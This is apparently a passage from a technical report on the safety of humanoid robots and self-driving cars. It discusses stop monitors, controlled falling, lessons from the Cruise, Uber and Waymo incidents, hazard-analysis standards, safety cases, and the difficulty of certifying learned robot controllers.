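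A monitor like this can raise the alarm too late or too often. At a balanced setting, it recognised about 94 per cent of both the safe and the unsafe moments. At the most cautious setting, it caught 99.4 per cent of the unsafe moments but also flagged 38 per cent of the safe ones, and a robot stopping that often would get little work done. With a grippier floor in the simulation, the share of unsafe moments it caught fell from 89 to 75 per cent, because a foot that can't slip a little is more likely to trip the robot when it brakes.

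In the test with the real G1, the monitor caught 94 per cent of the unsafe moments and recognised 70 per cent of the safe ones. The test covered only five runs of one task, and the team determined which moments were safe by replaying the recorded moments in simulation to see how each stop would have ended.

Sun and colleagues argue that catching more than 99 per cent of unsafe moments meets the requirements of SIL 2, a safety grade roughly equal to PL d. This is hard to accept, because if a robot entered one unsafe moment an hour, a monitor that missed 0.6 per cent of them would miss about six in a thousand hours, while PL d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Most misses would be harmless because nobody would need to stop the robot just then, but the miss rate would still be far above the PL d limit. The Siemens study, which shares some of the same authors, is more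 careful and describes the monitor's output as a probability that can't by itself support certification.

A robot warned that it will soon be unable to stop safely could stop early, or delay any stop until it can stop safely again. Delay makes sense if the arm is about to clear a shelf and nobody is near, but it is a poor choice if someone's hand is in the gripper.

### Crouching, curling up and falling well

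No controller can prevent every fall, so a robot also needs a safe way to fall. Prather and Keller's group outlined a rough scale for how a robot responds to a fault, a stop command or a loss of power.

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to every part at once |
| 1 | Uses brakes to take the energy out of its motion |
| 2 | Curls up to take less space and cover its dangerous surfaces, whatever is around it |
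| 3 | Checks its surroundings, then moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can |
| 3-1 | As Level 3, with enough reserve power to do so after losing its main supply |
| 4 | Moves at all times in such a way that a failure or power loss would endanger nobody nearby |

Crouching reduces the energy of a fall because the robot has a shorter distance to fall. If the centre of mass of a 66 kg robot is only 0.3 metres above its resting height, a fall releases about 190 joules instead of 520, which is still far above the limits for contact. Sitting down completely is better because the robot can then switch off its motors and stay where it is, which makes it fail-passive. However, it needs working balance control to sit down.

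Level 3 depends on cameras and planning software, which may be what failed, though it sounds safest to a layman. Level 4 doesn't depend on anything working after the fault, so it comes closest to the safety of a factory arm. The group's example is a robot that always holds a pose from which it would collapse away from people. This is feasible for a robot standing at a workbench with one person in front of it. It is much harder in a crowd, and a robot walking towards someone will generally fall forwards.

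Research on controlled falling goes back at least to 2002, when Japanese engineers developed falling motions for a biped and named them after *ukemi*, the art of falling safely in judo. The motions were meant to limit damage to the robot. This aim can conflict with protecting people, because landing on a person may damage the robot less than landing on the floor.

Other measures do not depend on sophisticated control. Prather and Keller's group mentions soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, air bags and overhead gantries that catch the robot in hazardous areas. A gantry is probably the most dependable of these, but it confines the robot to one place, which removes much of the reason for giving it legs.

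### From remote stop to Digit 5

Agility Robotics has changed the stopping system of its humanoid Digit several times as a result of deploying it in warehouses and factories. According to the company's own account, *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, much as in the Siemens cell. This created a new hazard, because the robot fell over when communication with the controller failed.

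The company then added an onboard safety controller to intervene if the main software made an error, and gave Digit a category 1 stop that also works when the link is lost. It also gave site staff a hand-held control pendant. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at PL d. That rating covers the controller's own functions and does not show that Digit will keep its balance during every stop. Agility evidently recognized this limit, because it kept every deployed robot behind barriers.

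Digit 5, which Agility unveiled on 15 September 2026, is meant to work without them. It uses cameras and AI software to detect people, and responds by moving out of the way, stopping or sitting down. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected".

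Sitting down early is a sensible way for a robot to deal with the problem of balance. It does the difficult part, lowering itself, while the person is still some distance away, so it has little height left to fall from by the time they are close. But it has to detect them in time, which a blind corner or a stack of boxes can prevent. Agility is keeping a manual backup. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot at once, and systems from FORT Robotics that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors.

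Agility has a clear commercial reason to remove the barriers. Its business chief, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. Digits have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but earlier models did that work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence that the robots are safe around people without them. Digit 5 ships in 2027, probably before ISO finishes its standard for robots that balance actively. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by Claims Journal, legged robots remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

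### The car that pulled over

Self-driving cars have a similar problem, because a car that has stopped in a motorway lane is stable but not safe. SAE's taxonomy therefore uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Depending on the situation, the car may stop in its lane or pull over first. Sun and colleagues apply the idea to humanoids, with the robot coming to a stable stand instead of pulling over.

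On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres, trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic would have been reasonable after a minor side impact. The brakes and steering followed the software's commands, and the car was already in the safest available condition before it began the manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk. The following month, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that the cars would stay put after a crash of this kind.

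The accident is evidence against any preset response that involves movement. A humanoid that has knocked a child down could injure the child again by curling up, sitting or taking one more step to steady itself. The robot's view is also most likely to be blocked just after a collision, and few of its cameras can see what is directly under it.

Cruise had a simple remedy because a car can stand still with its motor off. A humanoid with an injured person at its feet could also stand still, but only until its battery ran down or it lost its balance. Rescuers would have to support the robot before switching it off.

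## Hazard analysis and safety cases for self-driving vehicles

The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had working brakes and steering. Carmakers traditionally analysed the safety of electronics by looking for broken parts, and that approach would have found nothing wrong with the car. The industry has added methods for analysing harm that occurs while every part works. Robots with learned controllers need such methods too.

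### Faults and insufficient performance

ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety in road vehicles, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead sensor or a software bug. An engineer rates each hazard that a fault could cause on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S1 for light injuries to S3 for life-threatening ones.
- **Exposure** runs from E1 to E4, depending on how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter.
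- **Controllability** is C1 if at least 99 per cent of drivers could still avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90 per cent could, and C3 if fewer could.

The standard sets the grade using a table, which is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives the strictest grade, D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Totals below 7 require only ordinary quality control.

Suppose a fault stops a car's cruise control from braking behind slower traffic. The crash could kill (S3), and cars are often in traffic (E4). If nearly every driver would notice and brake (C1), the three numbers add up to 8 and the grade is B. In a driverless car, nobody can brake, so controllability becomes C3 and the grade rises to D. The target for dangerous hardware failures then tightens from one in 10 million hours to one in 100 million.

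This method grades only hazards caused by faults. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers two other sources of harm. One is insufficient performance, such as a camera that works as specified but can't make out a dark coat at night. The other is foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who falls asleep because the car seems to drive well by itself.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

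| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian waits at a red light | Area 2: a pedestrian crosses where there is no crosswalk |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd situation that the car would handle well | Area 3: an odd situation that nobody has thought of and the car would handle badly |

Engineers shrink area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, by improving the design or keeping the car out of those scenarios. They can shrink area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, only by searching for them in simulation, on test tracks and on the road. Nobody can measure area 3 directly, because its scenarios have not yet been identified.

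### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the car's decisions almost moment by moment.

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
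|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Switched back to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held back the brakes for one second |
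| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0 | Hit her at about 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The problem was in the design. Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It had to track someone steadily as a pedestrian before it could predict that they would cross, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

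Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms. If a crash was unavoidable even with the hardest braking the software allowed, the car would not brake hard just to soften the impact. But 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still nearly 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits.

Under ISO 21448, pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk belonged in area 2 (known hazardous scenarios). Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had encountered such pedestrians and been trained on them. A person with a bicycle could also repeatedly reset the software's memory, but this hazard was probably in area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) until the night of the crash.

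The crash also involved foreseeable misuse. Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies, and she was streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the camera recordings of the remaining one. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests because Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's.

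Afterwards, Uber changed the software's design rather than replacing a broken part. The revised software keeps an object's history when its classification changes, and brakes as hard as the limits allow even if that can only make a crash less severe.

### Analysing control instead of parts

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which suits such cases. It treats an accident as a failure to control a process, whether or not any part has failed. Leveson and John Thomas set out its four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). A household robot carrying a pan of hot oil past a small child is a good example to apply them to.

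The first step is to name the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Here, the loss is a child being burned, and the hazard is hot oil or hot metal within a child's reach.

The second step is to draw who controls what and the feedback each controller receives. A parent gives the robot a task. Its planning software turns the task into commands such as "walk", "grip" and "release", and its motion controller turns those into joint movements. Cameras and force sensors provide feedback. Each controller also has a model of the world, which can be wrong about things such as where the child is.

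The third step is to examine every command for ways it could be unsafe. The controller may fail to give a command when it is needed, or give it when it should not. It may also give the command too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Analysts then turn each unsafe control action into a design constraint that forbids it.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
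| Given when it should not be | The robot sets off with the pan while a child is close enough to reach it | The robot carries hot things only when it has just confirmed that no child is near its route |
| Missing when needed | A child runs up, and the robot does not move the pan out of reach | The robot always has a reachable place to put the pan that is too high for a child |
| Too early | The robot opens its hand before the pan is resting firmly on a surface | The robot lets go only when its force sensors show that the surface bears the pan's full weight |
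| Ends too soon | The robot stops guarding the pan and walks away while it is still hot | The robot stays until the pan has cooled, or leaves it where no child can reach |

To put a number on the first constraint, suppose the robot walks at one metre per second and, like the G1 in the Siemens cell, takes 1.1 seconds and 62 cm to stop. A toddler running at two metres per second covers 2.2 metres in that time and can reach another 40 cm. The child would have to be at least 3.2 metres away, which rules out many kitchens. Walking at a third of the speed only reduces the distance to 2.8 metres, because most of it comes from the child's running and reach. It is therefore more sensible to change the task, for example by letting the oil cool first or waiting until the child has left the room.

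STPA also treats "stop" as a command that can be unsafe. Braking at one metre per second squared makes the oil rise about 1.4 cm at the front of a 28-centimetre pan, and roughly twice that if the braking starts abruptly, so 3 cm between the oil and the rim is barely enough to prevent a spill. Cutting the power could make the robot drop the pan. An engineer who had listed the emergency stop as a protective measure might never have examined it as a source of burns.

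The fourth step is to ask why each unsafe action might happen. The child may be behind a kitchen island, so the robot's picture of the room is five seconds out of date. The software may classify a toddler under a blanket as "other", much as Uber's did with the woman in Tempe. Or the parent may say "go on", assuming the robot has seen the child, while the robot takes this to mean the way is clear.

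STPA suits a general-purpose robot better than a list of tasks does, because the robot may do thousands of tasks with a small set of commands. A rule about when to release a hot object, for example, applies to pans, kettles and irons. However, STPA gives no probabilities, its results depend on what the analysts think of, and it produces constraints without showing that the robot obeys them. For example, a constraint may require the robot to have just confirmed that no child is near, which is hard to guarantee with a camera.

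### Staying inside the operational design domain

A designer can avoid some hazards by narrowing a machine's operational design domain. Uber limited its Tempe tests to mapped, non-highway routes, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. The software prevented anyone from switching on the driving system outside the mapped routes, but the operator had to judge whether the weather was suitable.

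Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had trouble for a year with operating limits that a map could not define. On 20 April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, one of its empty cars detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at more times and places with a high risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

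In April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. In the filing that became NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it said the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause is typical of the problems STPA is designed to find, because two reasonable rules conflicted and the software followed the wrong one.

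Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June, but the update did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

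On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Its cars had been able to use freeways in five areas, including San Francisco and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

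By 30 November, Waymo had issued a new freeway recall covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. There is no final fix yet, so the vehicles are to stay off freeways. A second recall, which Waymo had already addressed in software, concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 recall of cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while the bus's lights were still flashing. In STPA's terms, the police-signal and school-bus failures are both stops that ended too soon.

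Waymo says that none of the recent freeway incidents caused a collision or an injury, and its own figures show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. But a fleet with a good average record can still repeat a specific failure, and that failure could endanger a construction worker standing behind cones.

The freeway case shows a basic limit of operational design domains. Excluding closed lanes works only if the car can detect that a lane is closed, which it had difficulty doing. The company can use a map to enforce an exclusion of all freeways, but it then loses a valuable service. A robot maker faces the same choice. A rule against carrying hot oil near a child depends on the robot detecting the child. A rule against carrying hot oil at all depends only on detecting the oil, but the owner then has to do the frying.

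### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case combines the results of hazard analyses into one structured argument. The argument starts with a top-level claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe for driverless rides in Phoenix", and breaks it into smaller claims, each supported by evidence.

Waymo's June remedy could be written as one branch of a safety case. The claim would be that the cars do not drive at speed through freeway construction zones. The argument would be that Waymo keeps them away from planned closures, that the software recognises other closures and slows the car, and that remote staff can help if a car enters one anyway. The evidence would be simulations, track tests and driving records. Writing out the argument makes its weak points easier to see. For example, an unreported closure with unusual cones might defeat the first two safeguards together, in which case they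 provide much less protection than they seem to.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers safety cases for autonomous vehicles. It lists many topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, including unusual road users, worn sensors and maintenance mistakes, but it doesn't require a particular sensor, test distance or crash rate. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that alert the developer when an assumption in the safety case is false. For example, eleven entries into closed lanes in six weeks would be a clear sign of a false assumption.

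*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) describes Waymo's approach. The top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and the argument covers three groups of hazards: architectural hazards from the hardware and software, behavioural hazards from how the car drives, and in-service hazards from running the cars as a public service. An engineer could use almost the same groups for a humanoid robot. The paper explains the method, but outsiders would need the evidence behind a particular release to judge whether Waymo applied it well.

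### How authorities approve driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require manufacturers to document a safety case, run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring the vehicles after launch (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

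The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that this approach replaces a single pass mark with a requirement that the manufacturer show the system poses no unreasonable risk. That wording leaves room for judgement, so two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same car.

The rules come in two versions because countries approve cars in two ways. In Europe and Japan, an authority approves a vehicle type before sale, and one version sets the conditions for that approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the other version gives governments common technical rules to put into national law. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain all supported the rules, and that UN officials expect them to enter into force in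 January 2027. Each country still has to apply them through its own procedures.

American regulators rely more on correcting problems after deployment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls like Waymo's, but it does not license driving systems before they go on the road. States decide who may operate on their roads, and their rules differ widely. At the time of the NTSB's report, Arizona asked companies testing without a person on board for a written statement that they met certain conditions, but had no process for checking it. California issues permits and can change them. It stopped Waymo's freeway driving by adding a restriction to the company's existing permit, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

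The permit was useful in November. Waymo had restricted its own freeway driving in the spring, but the nationwide pause in the autumn came only after California acted. A regulator that could only wait for a recall would have had to move more slowly or persuade the company.

### Applying the car methods to robots

The controllability scale in ISO 26262 transfers badly to household robots because it gives credit for an alert driver who can steer and brake. A toddler next to a humanoid has no such controls, and remote staff like those Sataua mentions at Waymo could not catch a falling pan. Nearly every hazard of a household robot would therefore be rated C3, the highest rating on that scale. A fault that could only cause light injuries would still get grade B if people were near the robot most of the time. The scheme would still work, but it would require high reliability from almost everything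 because one of its three scales would nearly always be at its maximum.

Homes also have no lane markings or traffic code. On a road, an engineer can use the code to decide what the car should do and to predict what other people will probably do. No code settles who goes first in a hallway, or whether a robot may step over a sleeping dog, so the maker has to write the rules. But relying on a code can be dangerous. Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing illegally outside crosswalks, and this contributed to a death.

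Learning from experience is harder when a robot's job involves touching people. When a car hits a person, something has gone wrong, and the car's sensors can usually record it. A care robot has to press on a person's body to help them out of a chair. A force of 100 newtons on the forearm may give them the help they asked for or start a bruise, and a force sensor can't distinguish the two. The robot's maker therefore can't count failures just by searching its records for contact, as a robotaxi company largely can.

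A maker's control over its machines also depends on who owns them. Waymo could narrow the operating conditions of 3,791 cars in a day because it owns them all. A family that has bought a robot may keep it offline, refuse an update that removes a favourite function, or sell it to someone unknown to the maker. Leasing would give the maker more control, though customers might reasonably dislike a robot that loses abilities overnight.

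STPA and safety cases transfer much better, because neither prescribes a design. A safety case can include claims about falls, hot oil and crushing grips as easily as claims about lanes. The UN rules apply only to road vehicles, but Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research at Warwick, calls their approach "technology neutral and use-case agnostic" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A rule requiring makers to justify their claims would only need different claims to work for a humanoid, whereas a rule specifying braking distances would be useless for one.

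The main objection to safety cases is that the developer writes the argument. A company that wants to launch a product will look for evidence that the product is safe, and it knows far more about the system than any reviewer. In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the serious fire hazard that their work should have revealed.

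Independent reviewers reduce this problem if they can see the raw data and can refuse approval without losing their next contract. Public reporting of incidents also helps, because it lets outsiders compare a company's claims with what happened. Without such checks, a safety case for a humanoid could be long and well organised but too optimistic.

Even an honest developer has to find evidence that a robot is safe. If a programmer wrote the rule for opening the robot's hand, it is simple to check whether the robot ever releases a hot pan too early. If a neural network controls the hand, no line of code contains the rule, so the developer needs another way to show that the network follows it.

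## Whether learned controllers can be certified

The evidence a developer can offer about a neural network depends partly on how it was trained. A humanoid usually runs several learned controllers at once, and they can be trained quite differently.

### How engineers train a robot

In imitation learning, a person steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. A training algorithm then adjusts a network until it outputs roughly the command the person gave in each recorded situation. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, called behaviour cloning. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that one early system learned delicate two-handed tasks from 50 demonstrations each. Physical Intelligence's general-purpose model π0 used about 10,000 hours of robot data.

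Reinforcement learning trains a robot without demonstrations. A simulated robot tries movements, a formula scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring movements more likely. Agility Robotics trained Digit's balance this way, according to *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, a customer story from NVIDIA, which makes the simulation software. Engineers varied floor friction, aisle widths and the force of shoves over millions of simulated practice runs, in which falls damage no hardware.

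Engineers build a vision-language-action model by taking a model trained on images and text from the web and training it further on robot data to output motions. Most such models for arms and hands output a short sequence of motions, called a chunk. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 takes 64 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 16 motions, which the robot carries out at 120 per second. The chunk lasts 0.13 seconds, so a hand moving at one metre per second travels 13 cm based on a single observation of the scene.

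Many current humanoids layer these methods. A vision-language-action model, trained largely by imitation, interprets the instruction and guides the arms and hands. Below it, a whole-body controller trained by reinforcement learning coordinates the legs, waist and arms and keeps the robot upright. SONIC, one such controller in Kadam and Parsa's survey, has at most 42 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while most of the recent vision-language-action models have 3 to 7 billion.

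Some experimental systems have no such layers. SENTINEL converts language instructions directly into joint movements on a Unitree G1, so there is no intermediate plan to check.

### The argument against certification

To certify a safety function, an engineer needs a complete specification, a design that reviewers can trace back to it, and failure rates for the parts. Critics of learned control argue that nobody can certify a learned policy because it has none of these.

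| What functional safety needs | Gate switch that stops a factory arm | Learned policy that puts down a hot pan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | "Cut the motor power whenever the gate is open" | Recorded demonstrations of people putting down pans |
| Traceable design | A circuit diagram and a short program | Billions of parameters, none of which stands for a requirement |
| Failure rates | Published figures for switches and relays | No wear, but the same kind of mistake whenever the same kind of situation recurs |

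The missing specification is a problem because demonstrations cover only the situations someone recorded. Five hundred recordings of a pan being placed on a shelf don't include the rule that no toddler may be standing underneath. But a safety function doesn't need a specification of the whole task. The earlier rule about releasing a pan only onto a surface that bears its weight works whether the hand's controller is learned or programmed, and an engineer can test it with a force sensor.

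This reply works less well for rules about people. Nobody can define in pixels what a child looks like, including a child under a blanket, so developers train a network to recognise children.

The second premise is that nobody can inspect a learned controller's design. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Arizona State University roboticist Ransalu Senanayake says of neural networks, "You can't go inside them and inspect." One could reply that engineers accept many things without inspecting their inner structure. For example, they approve a steel fence post after a load test without examining its crystals.

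Passing a set of tests doesn't guarantee that a learned controller will behave safely in the conditions between them. A steel post that holds 1,000 newtons will also hold 900, but a network that puts a cup down safely at two points on a table may still drop it halfway between them. Mathematicians can prove limits on the output of small networks with few inputs, so a compact balance controller is a better candidate for proof than a model with billions of parameters and several cameras.

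The third premise, about failure rates, is the weakest. A network doesn't wear out as a relay does, and robots with the same network share its mistakes. Some policies can respond differently to the same image, but this is because they build each motion from random noise, not because of wear.

However, the lack of a random failure rate can't by itself disqualify a learned policy, because ordinary software has none either and certifiers routinely approve it. The controller for a factory gate runs software, but the failure rate in its performance level counts only hardware failures. For software, ISO 13849-1 instead requires developers to write the requirements, review the design against them, follow coding rules, test each part and document every change.

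But the process relies heavily on a written specification and a readable design, so the first two premises apply here too. A developer can also estimate how often a policy errs in stated conditions, although this may take an enormous number of trials.

A learned policy is therefore a poor choice for a safety function, especially one that has to recognise people. A robot with a learned policy might still be certified if a separate, certified part can stop it, even if nobody trusts the policy. In a factory cell, the performance level likewise applies to the gate switch and not to the program that moves the castings.

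A walking robot can't rely on this alone, because its learned balance controller has to carry out the stop. That controller may therefore be the hardest part of a humanoid to certify, even though the model that chooses the robot's tasks makes more complicated decisions.

### Small errors that grow

An imitation policy's own mistakes can take it into situations its training didn't cover. Suppose a robot carrying a cup drifts a centimetre further left than any demonstrator went. The camera now shows a slightly unfamiliar view, so the next command is slightly worse and the drift grows.

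Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If a policy chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations its teacher met, then over T steps the expected number of extra mistakes is at most

T²ε

A robot's first mistake can happen at any of a task's T steps, each time with a probability of about ε, and can lead to mistakes in up to T steps, so the average number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. If ε is one in 10,000 and the robot makes ten decisions a second, a ten-second task has 100 steps and at most one extra mistake on average. A task ten times as long has up to 100. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the averages would be only 0.01 and 0.1. Mistakes grow with the square of the length in some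 tasks, but not in all.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the robot run its imperfect policy while an expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action. The network then trains again on all the data. The limit becomes roughly uTε, where u is the extra loss from one mistake if the expert took over straight afterwards. This is small if the cup is a centimetre off course, but large if the robot drops it, because the expert can't repair the damage. In that case the limit may be no better than before. The robot also has to make mistakes to learn from them, which makes this a poor method when a mistake could burn someone.

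Joints create a further difficulty. Counting right and wrong choices suits a game with a few buttons, but a joint can turn to any angle in its range. A network almost never reproduces the demonstrated angle exactly, so by this count it is wrong at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measured the size of the errors. They proved that for some control problems, the error in use is at least

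C × min(1.05^H × ε, cap)

Here H is the number of steps, ε is the error achievable on the teacher's own data, C is a constant, and the cap depends on how smooth the policy is. An error that grows by 5 per cent per step doubles about every 14 steps. If we ignore C and the cap, an error of 0.1 mm grows to 13 mm after 100 steps and to 1.7 metres after 200 steps, which take four seconds at 50 commands per second.

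The machines in this proof are stable, so the effect of a nudge dies away by itself. But two different machines can look the same in the demonstrations, so the learner can't use them to identify which machine it is controlling, and a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. In a simulation of such a machine, sending no commands eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies did.

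This worst case applies to fairly simple policies. Policies that output actions in chunks can avoid it, as can those that build motions from random noise, and many current models do both. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that sufficiently long chunks keep the robot stable, provided the robot is stable while it carries out commands without feedback.

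An arm bolted to a table roughly meets that condition, but a biped doesn't, because it falls over without constant correction. For unstable machines, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from demonstrations can keep errors from growing exponentially in the worst case. Demonstrations that cover many situations help, and Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to some of them so that the teacher has to show how to recover. Reinforcement learning also suits balance well because the policy practises recovering from its own mistakes.

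A learned controller's low error on recorded demonstrations gives a certifier weak evidence about how a long task will end, although this evidence is the easiest to collect.

### Success rates on real robots

Tests on real robots provide better evidence, and the results have improved quickly. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), Physical Intelligence's model successfully folded shirts 80 per cent of the time with a pair of heavy arms, although its training data included no laundry tasks done with them. Ten expert operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time by remote control. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, the model clearly outperformed the company's earlier models across 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each.

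*WLA³* (2026) varied the lighting, background and object positions in six tasks on AgiBot's G1, a different robot from Unitree's G1. Its model succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 66.2 per cent for Physical Intelligence's older π0.5. WholeBodyVLA, a system in Kadam and Parsa's survey that also has to control a humanoid's legs, succeeded 78 per cent of the time on the AgiBot X2.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) ran 4,284 trials of seven policies at seven universities for *RoboArena*. The evaluators made up their own tasks, which makes it harder for developers to tune a policy to the test, but the result is mainly a ranking of the policies. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested nine policies on tabletop tasks, with 270 attempts per policy in 90 fixed scenes, so other laboratories can repeat the test.

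Simulations make it easier to change one thing at a time. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested how the language model Gemma coordinated a robot and networked household devices, first in one simulated house and then in ten others. It counted only tasks that a hand-written program could complete in the new houses. The table compares the results with those from two variations on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

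| What changed | Success before | Success after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects moved slightly (OpenVLA and π0) | Over 90% | 0% | Kadam and Parsa |
| Camera angle or starting pose (several models) | About 95% | Under 30% | Kadam and Parsa |
| Different home (Gemma) | 60.3% | 42.0% | *HomeLoop* |

The drop to zero suggests that the older models had largely memorised where the objects were. Newer models do better. For example, π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time in one group of tasks after the objects were moved. Even so, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that trained on over 100,000 hours of real robot motion and completed only 57.4 per cent of the household tasks in RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, which was 10.8 points better than any earlier method.

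*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that these policies are usually more sensitive to changes in camera angle or starting position than to changes in lighting or background. A household robot with a bent camera mount may therefore perform worse than one in a dim room.

### Failing a task and endangering someone

A robot's success rate on a task doesn't measure how safe it is. A robot can fail to fold a shirt without hurting anybody, and one that folds the shirt perfectly but hits a child with its elbow still counts as successful if the evaluator looks only at the shirt. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation* points out that benchmarks for general-purpose policies concentrate on unfamiliar conditions and not on repeatability, speed or safety.

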